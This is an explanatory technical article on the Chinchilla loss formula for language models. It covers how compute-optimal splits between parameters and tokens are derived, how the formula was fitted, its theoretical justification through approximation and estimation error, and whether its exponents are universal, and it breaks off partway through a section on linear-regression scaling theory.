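# The Chinchilla loss formula: its derivation, how it is fitted, and whether its exponents are stable

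## What the formula says and how it splits a compute budget

The Chinchilla loss formula uses a language model's size and the amount of text it trains on to estimate how well it will predict text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to several hundred training runs at the AI company DeepMind. It is named after Chinchilla, the model they then trained to test their conclusions. Developers use the formula to decide how large a model to train with a given compute budget and to forecast the results of future runs. Equations that relate a model's performance to its scale are called scaling laws, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe this formula as the most widely used form.

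### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to compute those probabilities from the input. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, adjusts the parameters step by step so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

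The loss L is the average cross-entropy of these predictions, measured in nats. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions in the text. The loss at a single position is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, and zero if it was one. Uniform guessing over the 50,257-token vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) would give a loss of 10.8 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the typical probability on the right token (the geometric mean) is about 13.5%. The loss depends on how the tokeniser splits the text, so losses from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

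Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple estimate of it. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That is 6N per token, and over D tokens

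C ≈ 6ND.

The 6ND estimate leaves out some smaller terms, such as those that grow with context length. They matter little here. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted operations in more detail for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

### The five constants

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^alpha + B/D^beta

and Hoffmann and colleagues published rounded values for its five constants. The exponents are alpha = 0.34 and beta = 0.28, the numerators are A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, and E is 1.69 nats.

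E is the irreducible loss, the level that L approaches as N and D grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. The parameter term, A/N^alpha, is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The data term, B/D^beta, is the extra loss from training on limited text for a limited number of steps. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss.

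Both terms are power laws, so multiplying N by a given factor always changes the parameter term by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters cuts the parameter term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 18%. On a plot with logarithmic axes, each term is a straight line with a slope of minus alpha or minus beta, but the total loss is not a straight line because it includes the constant E.

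A and B are easier to interpret through the model and dataset sizes at which their terms equal one nat, since A itself, 406.4, is nominally the parameter term of a model with one parameter. With the published constants, the parameter term equals one nat at about 47 million parameters and the data term at about 2.2 billion tokens, both a little below the range of the experiments. Beyond those sizes, the terms fall slowly because the exponents are small. Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as many tokens.

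The formula also assumes that model size and training data affect the loss independently, because it adds their terms. Doubling N from a given size lowers the predicted loss by the same number of nats whether the model trains on ten billion tokens or ten trillion, and the predicted loss of a model of fixed size stays above E + A/N^alpha however much text it trains on.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's Gopher, a model that came before Chinchilla, has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters and trained on nearly five times the tokens. Putting both into the formula gives the following, in nats per token:

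| | Parameters | Tokens | E | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher's parameter term is already close to zero, while its data term is five times as large. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.03 nats, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla also used slightly more compute, with 6ND coming to 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs against Gopher's 5.0 × 10^23. Cutting Chinchilla's training to 1.2 trillion tokens would equalise the compute, and the formula would still predict a loss about 0.05 nats lower than Gopher's.

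A gap of 0.05 nats means the typical probability on the right token is about 5% higher, and it equals a sixth of Gopher's reducible loss.

### Deriving the compute-optimal split

Suppose that C is fixed. A larger model then leaves room for fewer tokens, and the question is which N and D give the lowest loss. Write K for C/6, so that D = K/N. The reducible loss becomes a function of N alone:

A/N^alpha + B N^beta / K^beta

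The first part falls as N grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives the condition for the optimum:

alpha A/N^alpha = beta B/D^beta

Adding 1% to N lowers the loss by about alpha percent of the parameter term, adding 1% to D lowers it by about beta percent of the data term, and either change uses 1% more compute. At the optimum these two reductions are equal, since otherwise shifting compute towards the larger one would lower the loss further. The optimum is unique because, for a fixed budget, the reducible loss is a convex function of log N. For Gopher the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so a small amount of extra compute would have lowered the loss about four times as much if spent on tokens rather than parameters.

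Substituting D = K/N into the condition and solving for N gives the solution that Hoffmann and colleagues report:

N_opt = G (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) (C/6)^b

where G = (alpha A / beta B)^(1/(alpha+beta)), a = beta/(alpha+beta) and b = alpha/(alpha+beta).

The allocation exponent a (not to be confused with alpha) sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. It has beta in its numerator because a smaller beta makes the data term shrink more slowly, so more of any new compute has to go into tokens to keep the two sides in balance, and the model grows more slowly. If alpha and beta are equal, a is one half, parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. The rounded constants give G = 1.34 and a = 0.45, so with ten times the compute, the best model should be 2.8 times as large and trained on 3.5 times as many tokens.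 Hoffmann and colleagues report a as 0.46, from exponents with more decimal places.

The same algebra shows how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows, if the compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens. At the optimum, the data term is alpha/beta times the parameter term, so the reducible loss is proportional to A/N_opt^alpha. It therefore falls as C^(-alpha beta/(alpha+beta)), which Lourie and colleagues also derive. With the published constants, the exponent is -0.154. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about 91 times the compute, with 7.7 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens.

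For the compute used to train Chinchilla, the rounded constants give an optimum of about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.93. Chinchilla has more than twice as many parameters, but its predicted loss is less than 0.01 nats higher. Because loss changes so little near the optimum, a moderate error in model size raises loss only slightly. This also makes the optimum hard to locate from measured losses, and a fit can predict loss well while being wrong about the best model size by a factor of two.

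### Earlier learning curves

The parts of the formula are much older than large language models. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, modelled a classifier's test error as a + b/l^alpha, where l is the number of training examples and a is the error that more examples cannot remove. Like researchers today, they wanted to avoid spending weeks training a poor design. From three measurements on up to 12,000 handwritten digits, they predicted that a new network would make less than half the errors of an older one when trained on the full set of 60,000, and the full training run agreed well with the prediction. They also measured training error, which approaches the same limit as test error from the opposite side, so they could estimate that limit directly from the sum of the two. The Chinchilla fit can't do this because training loss and test loss are nearly the same when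 each token appears only once, so E has to be estimated from the curvature of a single set of losses.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data across machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that most earlier theory predicted. Better architectures lowered the error curves without making them steeper. Their translation experiments also show that exponents from different papers may not be comparable, because they depend on how model size is chosen and which formula is fitted. Fitting a power law plus a constant to two models of fixed size gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When the researchers instead used the best model size for each amount of data and fitted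 no constant, the exponent dropped to about 0.13.

The same caution applies to the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found, which does not contradict an alpha of 0.34. They fitted the whole loss as a power law in model size, with no constant. For a model with a billion parameters and unlimited data, the Chinchilla formula gives a parameter term of 0.35 and a total loss of 2.04. A power law fitted to the total loss near that size would have an exponent of about 0.06.

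The joint formula first appears in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019). Rosenfeld and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on many fractions of nine datasets, six of images and three of text. With the amount of data fixed, error fell roughly as a power law in model size, then levelled off at a value set by the amount of data. With model size fixed, error fell roughly as a power law in the amount of data, then levelled off at a value set by model size. The general form that fits both observations is a sum of two power laws and a constant, where the coefficient and exponent of each power law may depend on the other variable. Rosenfeld and colleagues then simplified this form by making the coefficients and exponents constant, which gives the Chinchilla formula with different letters (their alpha is the exponent for data and their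 beta is the exponent for model size).

So constant exponents began as a simplification, and Rosenfeld and colleagues said they were not claiming to have found the true underlying law. Their formula still predicted full-scale error to within about 5% on ImageNet (images) and WikiText-103 (text), using models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. They also wrapped the sum in a function that caps the error at the level of random guessing. The Chinchilla formula has no such cap, so its predicted loss goes to infinity as N or D approaches zero, and it cannot hold for very small models or very short runs.

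### The 2022 experiment

Before 2022, developers mostly followed Kaplan and colleagues, who had estimated the allocation exponent at 0.73. That exponent implies that most additional compute should go into larger models, and several of the largest models of the time, including Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3, were trained on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues re-examined the allocation by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Because no run used the whole corpus, they used the smoothed training loss to estimate the loss on new text. They estimated the optimal allocation in three ways.

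Approach 1 uses whole training curves. The team trained each model size, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss, and they fitted a power law to the model sizes of those runs.

Approach 2 fixes the compute budget and varies the model size. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, Hoffmann et al. trained models of different sizes, choosing the number of tokens so that each run used exactly that budget. Plotting final loss against model size for one budget gives a valley-shaped IsoFLOP curve. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law through the nine lowest points. Neither Approach 1 nor Approach 2 needs the loss formula.

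Approach 3, the parametric fit, estimates E, A, B, alpha and beta together from the final losses of both sets of runs, then derives the optimum from these estimates using the algebra above.

| | Allocation exponent a | Compute-optimal tokens for a model of 67 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 trillion |
| Approach 2 | 0.49 | 1.7 trillion |
| Approach 3 | 0.46 | 4.1 trillion |

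Hoffmann and colleagues stressed the agreement between the exponents, and all three are far from 0.73. The last column shows less agreement, because a difference of a few hundredths in a changes the recommended amount of text by a factor of more than two at Chinchilla's scale. The outlier is the approach that produced the famous constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later traced the discrepancy to a fitting procedure that stopped too early, and published corrected constants.

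For Gopher's compute budget, the three approaches suggested a model of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla at the upper end of that range, partly because of how much text they had. It beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. This shows that Gopher was too large for its budget, but it constrains the formula's constants much less, because these were the only two comparable runs at that scale and any of the three estimates of a would have favoured the smaller model.

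## Deriving the formula from Bayes risk, approximation error and estimation error

Hoffmann and colleagues justified the three terms of the Chinchilla formula in an appendix to their paper. They start from an identity that holds for any learning system, then add assumptions that make the terms for model size and training power laws. The assumption that matters most in practice is that limited training adds the same loss for models of every size.

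### Four predictors

Let x be the tokens so far and y the next token. A fixed probability distribution P generates the pairs of x and y, and x can have any length up to the longest context the model accepts. A predictor f turns x into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and f(x)_y is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The expected risk of f is its average loss over the whole distribution:

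L(f) = E[-log f(x)_y]

The equation printed in the appendix omits the minus sign. Minimising it as printed would select predictors that give the actual next token a probability near zero, so the omission is clearly a slip, and it doesn't affect the fits.

The Bayes predictor, f*, has the lowest expected risk of all possible functions. It outputs the true probability of each next token given the context. Its loss is the Bayes risk, which E represents in the formula. For any other predictor, the excess loss L(f) - L(f*) is the average over contexts of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

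sum over y of P(y|x) log[P(y|x) / f(x)_y],

which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative.

The next predictor, f_N, has the lowest expected risk of all transformers with N parameters, a set that Hoffmann and colleagues call H_N. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Finding f_N would take unlimited text and perfect optimisation.

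A developer has only D tokens. The empirical-risk minimiser, here f_fit, is the member of H_N with the lowest average loss on those tokens. Training doesn't reach f_fit either, because developers usually pass over the text only once. They end up with a model, here f_run, after a finite number of gradient steps, each of which adjusts the parameters using one batch of tokens. The appendix marks f_fit with a hat and f_run with a bar.

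A toy example shows how the four differ. Suppose a text is made of the letters a and b, and each letter repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. The models are too small to use context, so each can only output one fixed probability for a. In the long run, half the letters are a, but in the training sample 70% are. Training starts from a probability of 0.5 and stops at 0.6, before reaching the sample's 0.7.

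| Predictor | Probability of a | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| f* (Bayes) | 0.9 after a, 0.1 after b | 0.325 |
| f_N (best of its size) | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| f_fit (best fit to the sample) | 0.7 | 0.780 |
| f_run (result of training) | 0.6 | 0.714 |

### The identity and what the formula adds to it

Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss of the trained model as

L(f_run) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) - L(f*)] + [L(f_run) - L(f_N)]

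On the right-hand side, L(f*) and L(f_N) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave L(f_run). In the toy example, 0.714 = 0.325 + 0.368 + 0.020, up to rounding. The equation would also hold for a decision tree or a lookup table, or with any other predictor in place of f_N. The definitions of f* and f_N add only that neither bracket can be negative, since f* is the best predictor of all and f_N is the best of its size.

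The term L(f_N) - L(f*) is the approximation error. The term L(f_run) - L(f_N) is the extra loss from training once on a finite text, which we can call the "training shortfall".

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) splits the same loss differently, using the training loss as the intermediate quantity. Its "approximation gap" is the training loss minus the irreducible error, and its "generalisation gap" is the test loss minus the training loss. For language models that see most tokens only once or a few times, the generalisation gap is very small, so nearly all the reducible loss counts as approximation gap. The Chinchilla formula, by contrast, assigns 0.25 of Gopher's 0.30 nats of reducible loss to limited training. Both accounts can be correct because they use similar names for different quantities.

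For a fixed architecture, text distribution and training recipe, the identity amounts to

L(N, D) = E + g(N) + h(N, D)

where g is the approximation error and h is the training shortfall. By definition, g depends on N and not on D. But h can depend on both, because f_run and f_N are both models of size N. To get from here to the Chinchilla formula, Hoffmann and colleagues assume that g is a power of N, that h is a power of D, and that h does not depend on N at all. The last of these is the separability assumption. Without it, B and beta could take different values for each model size.

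The formula that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted two years earlier shows how little the identity settles. As Sarkar, in *Origins and Design of Neural Scaling Laws*, writes it, the loss is

(u + v)^alpha_D, where v = D_c/D and u = (N_c/N)^(alpha_N/alpha_D),

with fitted constants N_c, D_c, alpha_N and alpha_D. With unlimited data this becomes (N_c/N)^alpha_N, and whatever a finite D adds to that is the training shortfall. Because the outer exponent alpha_D is well below one, the same D adds more loss to a large model than to a small one. So this formula fits the decomposition as well as the Chinchilla formula does, yet its training shortfall grows with N.

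### Estimation error and optimisation error

The empirical-risk minimiser drops out of Hoffmann and colleagues' final equation. Putting it back splits the training shortfall in two:

L(f_run) - L(f_N) = [L(f_fit) - L(f_N)] + [L(f_run) - L(f_fit)]

The bracket L(f_fit) - L(f_N) is the estimation error, the extra loss from fitting a sample instead of the whole distribution. The bracket L(f_run) - L(f_fit) is the optimisation error, the change in loss from stopping before the best fit to the sample. In the toy example, the estimation error is 0.087 and the optimisation error is -0.067. The optimisation error can be negative because a model that stops early may avoid fitting some of the chance patterns in the sample.

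*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) introduced this three-way split into approximation, estimation and optimisation error to study learning under a limit on computing time. In this framework, a developer chooses the family of models, the number of training examples and a tolerance, which is how far above its minimum the training loss may remain. Larger families have lower approximation error but higher estimation error, and take longer to train. More examples reduce estimation error but also lengthen training. A looser tolerance saves time but increases optimisation error.

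Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale when it is limited by the number of available examples, and large-scale when it is limited by computing time. For small-scale problems, a developer can optimise until the optimisation error is negligible, which leaves the classical trade-off between approximation and estimation error. For large-scale problems, it can be better to optimise roughly and use the saved time to process more examples. Bottou and Bousquet concluded that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each example, is among the best of the algorithms they compared at reaching a low test error in limited time, even though it is among the worst at minimising training loss. Choosing N and D for a fixed compute budget is a large-scale problem in this sense.

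One-pass training ties the amount of optimisation to the amount of data, because the number of gradient steps is D divided by the batch size. A fit that varies only N and D can't separate the effect of a larger sample from the effect of more steps, so B/D^beta includes both. The constants B and beta therefore depend on the training recipe as well as the text. Changing the batch size or learning rate can change the loss at the same N and D, and Hoffmann and colleagues say they set the batch size by "well-tested heuristics".

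### Why one half was the expected exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for each exponent to be near one half. For the approximation error, they cited *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Siegel and Xu, 2019), which proves that a network with a single hidden layer of n units can approximate a function on a bounded region with an error of at most a constant times n^(-1/2). The function must have a finite Barron norm, which roughly means that its rapid oscillations are weak. The proof writes the function as an average over infinitely many hidden units and then keeps only n of them, so the error falls as 1/√n for the same reason that the error of a sample mean does. With a fixed number of inputs, the number of parameters N is proportional to n, which suggests that the approximation error falls as N^(-1/2).

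The units don't quite match, though. Siegel and Xu's theorem bounds the norm of the error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The excess loss of a language model is a KL divergence, and when the errors are small compared with the probabilities themselves, it is approximately

½ × sum over y of [P(y|x) - f(x)_y]² / P(y|x),

which is quadratic in the error. If the norm of the error falls as n^(-1/2), this quantity falls as 1/n. So for small errors, the theorem would suggest an exponent of 1 instead of one half, even before asking whether it applies to deep transformers reading discrete tokens.

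For the training shortfall, Hoffmann and colleagues cited *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) for the claim that stochastic gradient methods converge no faster than D^(-1/2). That paper is the origin of these methods, but it does not contain this rate. Robbins and Monro wanted to find the input at which an unknown function reaches a given value, using only noisy measurements. Their procedure moves the current guess up or down after the nth measurement, by a step that shrinks roughly as 1/n. They proved that the mean squared distance from the right answer tends to zero, but they did not show how quickly or claim that the procedure was efficient. SGD applies the same idea to finding where a gradient is zero.

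The rates themselves appear in the review that Hoffmann and colleagues cite next, Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014). A convex function is one whose graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points, so it has no separate valleys in which an algorithm could get stuck. After t steps of SGD on a convex function, the expected excess over the minimum is at most

R M √(2/t)

where R measures the size of the region searched and M bounds the typical size of the noisy gradients. If the function also curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, the bound improves to a constant divided by t. Depending on the curvature, then, theory offers an exponent of one half or 1. Taking one half supposes the less favourable case.

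The fitted exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, are both below one half. Hoffmann and colleagues remarked that the data exponent was expected to fall below the limit of one half, but not this far below, and they urged developers to look for models and training methods with higher exponents. If the data exponent were 0.5, halving the data term would take four times as many tokens instead of 12 times.

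### Why a bound does not fix the exponent

An upper bound holds for a whole class of problems, and the error on a particular problem can fall faster. For example, an error of 5/D satisfies a bound of 10/√D at every sample size D, but it falls with an exponent of 1, while the bound's exponent is 1/2. Bubeck similarly notes that the general convergence result does not settle the rate for specific functions, and that researchers have proved faster convergence for squared loss and for logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy.

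If an upper bound of order N^(-1/2) applied to transformers and text, the approximation error would eventually have to fall at least that fast, so the fitted exponent of 0.34 could not hold indefinitely. Either language doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, or the experiments are too small to show the eventual rate. Measurements over a limited range can't easily distinguish these explanations. For example, a bound of 17,500/√N lies above the parameter term, calculated with the published constants, throughout Hoffmann and colleagues' range of model sizes, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. At the small end, the bound is 2.1 nats and the fitted term is 0.87, while at the large end they are nearly equal. Since theorems of this kind rarely come with constants that can be calculated for text, they rule out very little.

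The D^(-1/2) limit on convergence is a worst-case lower bound, meaning that no method can guarantee faster convergence on every convex problem with noisy gradients. A beta below one half is consistent with this bound, as Hoffmann and colleagues observed, but so is a beta above one half if the text is easier than the worst case.

Bottou and Bousquet acknowledged that they relied on upper bounds. They wrote that researchers often accept such bounds as a realistic picture of convergence, and that the bounds can otherwise serve as guarantees. For language models, a bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new tokens can be much larger than the actual gap. In an illustrative calculation with 20 tokens per parameter and a training loss of about 2 nats, Finzi and colleagues obtain a bound of about 1.8 nats. The gap observed in practice is a small fraction of that.

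### Classical bounds in which model size raises the estimation error

The classical theory does not support separability in general. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, trained to minimise squared error. He writes N for the number of training examples, which corresponds to D in the Chinchilla formula. With that change of letter, his bound on the average squared error is, up to constant factors,

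C_f²/n + (nd/D) log D

where C_f measures how strongly the target function oscillates. The part C_f²/n bounds the approximation error, and the rest bounds the estimation error. Such a network has n(d + 2) + 1 parameters, so when d is large, nd is roughly the number of parameters. The bound on the estimation error therefore grows in proportion to model size and shrinks, apart from the logarithm, in proportion to the amount of data.

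To find the best width for a given D, set the derivative with respect to n to zero:

C_f²/n² = (d/D) log D, so n = C_f √(D/(d log D))

At this width both parts equal C_f √((d/D) log D). The total therefore falls as D^(-1/2), apart from the logarithm, even though each part has an exponent of 1 when the other variable is fixed. Barron's exponent of one half is the rate for a network whose size grows with the data. It differs from beta, which describes the effect of more data on a model of fixed size.

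Doubling the width from this optimum halves the approximation part and doubles the estimation part, which raises the bound by 25%. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger N always lowers the predicted loss, so there is no such optimum.

The difference also affects how to divide a compute budget. Suppose the data term were B N^gamma/D^beta, where gamma measures how strongly it grows with model size. Substituting D = K/N and minimising, as in the derivation of the compute-optimal split, gives an allocation exponent of

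a = beta/(alpha + beta + gamma)

Barron's bound, without its logarithm, has all three exponents equal to 1, so a is one third. Dropping N from the estimation error would raise a to one half. Even a weak dependence on N matters over a long extrapolation. With the rounded Chinchilla exponents and a gamma of 0.05, doubling the model size would raise the data term by only 3.5%, but a would fall from 0.45 to 0.42. A thousandfold increase in compute would make the best model 18 times as large, instead of 23 times.

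Bottou and Bousquet use similar bounds for models that are linear in their parameters. In terms of N and D, their simplest bound on the estimation error is a constant times √(N/D). Under more favourable conditions, the error falls as (N/D) log(D/N) raised to a power between 1/2 and 1.

A bound that depends only on N/D does not improve as language models grow if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. At 20 tokens per parameter, for example, N/D is 0.05 for a model of any size. Measured losses still fall with scale at a fixed ratio, so at large scales the estimation error must either be well below the bound or be falling for reasons the bound leaves out. The results of Barron and of Bottou and Bousquet show that the training shortfall can depend on model size, but not how much it does in practice.

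### Whether dimension-free convergence removes N from the data term

Hoffmann and colleagues had a reason for leaving N out. They expected the convergence rate of stochastic gradient methods to be "dimension free", meaning that it does not depend on the number of parameters, and to depend only on the smoothness of the loss. They therefore assumed that the training shortfall depends on D alone. (The appendix says this of the second term of the formula but plainly means the third.)

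For convex problems this is a serious argument, because it replaces the empirical-risk minimiser with the model that training produces, and the two can behave very differently. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied how many examples an empirical-risk minimiser needs to avoid overfitting. In terms of N and D, the minimiser's worst-case error is of order N/D + 1/√D, up to logarithmic factors. SGD guarantees an error of order 1/√D for any number of parameters, provided the search region and the gradients are bounded.

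*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a convex problem with six times as many parameters as examples in which, with probability at least one half, the empirical-risk minimiser is unique and has a large error on new data. Any model that comes very close to minimising the training loss also fails, yet SGD can learn the same problem. A bound on f_fit is therefore not evidence that f_run depends on N in the same way. Results about SGD are more relevant, because each gradient step in one-pass training uses fresh text.

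However, the bound R M √(2/t) may still depend on the number of parameters, N, because Bubeck notes that R and the size of the gradients may depend on it. One example in his review is a form of SGD that updates one randomly chosen parameter at a time. The average squared size of its noisy gradients is proportional to N, so the general bound gives an error proportional to √(N/t), and reaching a given accuracy takes N times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. *Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010) gives a similar result for gradients with independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate, and a matching lower bound showing that the number of steps has to grow in proportion to N.

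The same thing can happen in Bottou and Bousquet's analysis of SGD near the minimum. Their error bound falls as 1/t, with a constant that involves the trace of GH^(-1), where G is the covariance of the gradients and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss is cross-entropy and the model can represent the true distribution exactly, G and H are equal at the optimum and the trace is the number of parameters. The corresponding textbook value for the estimation error of a maximum-likelihood fit is N/(2D) nats. For Gopher that would be 0.47 nats, more than the 0.30 nats of total reducible loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for it. The textbook value assumes many more examples than parameters and a well-behaved optimum, and Gopher meets neither condition. Its parameter count probably far exceeds its effective number of dimensions, but the effective number could still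 grow with N.

A transformer's loss is not convex in its parameters either, so none of these guarantees carries over directly. Hoffmann and colleagues also didn't use the same settings at every model size. For example, in their Approach 1 runs they lowered the maximum learning rate from 2 × 10^-4 for the smallest models to 1.25 × 10^-4 for the largest. Even a valid bound that did not contain N would only limit how large the training shortfall could be, and the shortfall could still vary with N below that limit.

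The fit gives another reason for caution, because the theorem that would remove N from the bound also limits the error to order D^(-1/2), while the fitted data term falls only as D^(-0.28). Large constants could reconcile the two over a limited range, as with the parameter term, but then the theorem would not determine the measured losses. Since the data do not follow the theorem's rate, it is hard to justify relying on the theorem for the independence from N.

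At least one classical result has the same additive shape as the Chinchilla formula. Sarkar cites a bound for random-feature models, which fix the hidden units at random and train only the output weights. With m features and K examples, the error is at most a constant times 1/√m + 1/√K. The number of features doesn't affect the data term because the analysis limits the size of the output weights instead of counting them. Separate terms for model size and data are thus plausible when something other than the parameter count controls how much a model can overfit, and theorists have proved the additive form for some simplified models.

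No such proof exists for transformers, and Sarkar describes the Chinchilla form as "a structured empirical ansatz, not a theorem". He recommends fitting a separable formula first, then fitting the loss against one variable at several fixed values of the other and checking whether the coefficients change between those values. If B or beta changes with N, the formula needs a term that combines N and D.

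## What theory predicts for the exponents

The decomposition doesn't determine alpha and beta, and the classical rates of 1/2 and 1 don't match the fitted values. Theorists have since proposed two main explanations. One derives the exponents from the statistics of the training data, so code and novels could have different values of beta. The other derives them from mechanisms that nearly all language models share, so alpha and beta would be about 1/3 in all of them and only E, A and B would vary.

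Anyone fitting the formula has to decide, if only implicitly, whether to treat the exponents as universal. If they are universal, a developer with a new corpus can hold alpha and beta fixed and estimate three constants instead of five, which takes fewer runs and gives steadier extrapolations. If they depend on the data, fixing them at the wrong values causes an error that grows with the distance extrapolated.

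### Linear regression with a power-law spectrum

The most complete derivation from data concerns linear regression. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, studied Gaussian inputs with infinitely many coordinates and an output that is a weighted sum of those coordinates plus noise. The variances of the input along its principal directions form its spectrum, and they fall as i^(-s) for the ith direction, with s greater than 1. The model sees N random combinations of the coordinates and fits one weight to each. It trains by one pass of SGD over D samples. (Lin and colleagues write a for s, M for the number of parameters and N for the number of samples.)

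If the true weights are random with the same variance in every direction, the noise has variance 1 and the first steps are small enough, the expected squared error is

L(N, D) = 1 + Θ(N^(-(s-1))) + Θ(D_eff^(-(s-1)/s))

where D_eff = D/log D, and Θ(x) stands for a quantity between two fixed multiples of x. The constant is the noise, which no model can predict.

Both exponents come from the same sum. Direction i adds about i^(-s) to the error until the model learns it. A model with N parameters can represent roughly the N strongest directions, and the others add up to

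sum over i > N of i^(-s) ≈ N^(-(s-1))/(s-1).

SGD needs about 1/v steps to learn a direction with variance v. After D steps, it has learned the directions whose variance i^(-s) is above 1/D, which are roughly the first D^(1/s). Replacing N with D^(1/s) in the sum gives the data exponent, (s-1)/s.

A spectrum with s = 1.5 therefore gives alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.33, and s = 2 gives alpha = 1 and beta = 0.5. Lin and colleagues simulated both cases and fitted a constant plus two power laws to the errors. The fitted exponents were 0.54 and 0.34 for s = 1.5, and 1.07 and 0.49 for s = 2.

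The theorem also implies that beta = alpha/(1 + alpha). An alpha of 0.34 gives a beta of 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. But the 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has alpha = 0.348 and beta = 0.366, while the theorem gives a beta of 0.26 for that alpha. Lin and colleagues also let the true weights shrink or grow along the spectrum. In the cases they solve, with well-chosen step sizes, this can make beta smaller than alpha/(1 + alpha) but never larger, so the model cannot produce the refit's values.

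The theorem does not establish that the two terms add. A formula that uses the larger of the two terms instead of their sum would satisfy the same Θ statement, because the larger of two positive numbers is always between half their sum and their sum.

The result depends on the power law in the data. Lin and colleagues proved that if the spectrum instead falls as 1/i times a power of log i, the error falls only as a power of log N and log D. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) found in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* that if a power-law spectrum stops at some direction, the loss levels off once the model has used up the range of the power law.

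Even with a fixed spectrum, the training algorithm can change beta. *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) analysed a very similar model. Ordinary momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step, gave the same exponents as SGD. A schedule that adjusts the momentum during training raised the data exponent. For s = 1.5, the paper's formulas give a data exponent of up to 0.44, compared with 0.33 for SGD.

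### How model size enters the estimation error

Lin and colleagues wanted to explain why the Chinchilla formula has no counterpart to the error that grows with model size in the classical bounds. In their regression problem this error, the variance that comes from fitting noise in the sample, does exist, and it is of order

min(N, D_eff^(1/s)) / D_eff.

For a small model, the variance is N/D_eff, much like the bounds of Barron and of Bottou and Bousquet. For a large model, it doesn't depend on N. If s = 1.5 and the effective sample size is one million, SGD learns about 10,000 directions. Up to constant factors, a model with 1,000 parameters then has an approximation error of 0.03 and a variance of 0.001. With 10,000 parameters, both are 0.01. With a million parameters, the variance is still 0.01, because SGD has not run long enough to fit noise in the extra directions.

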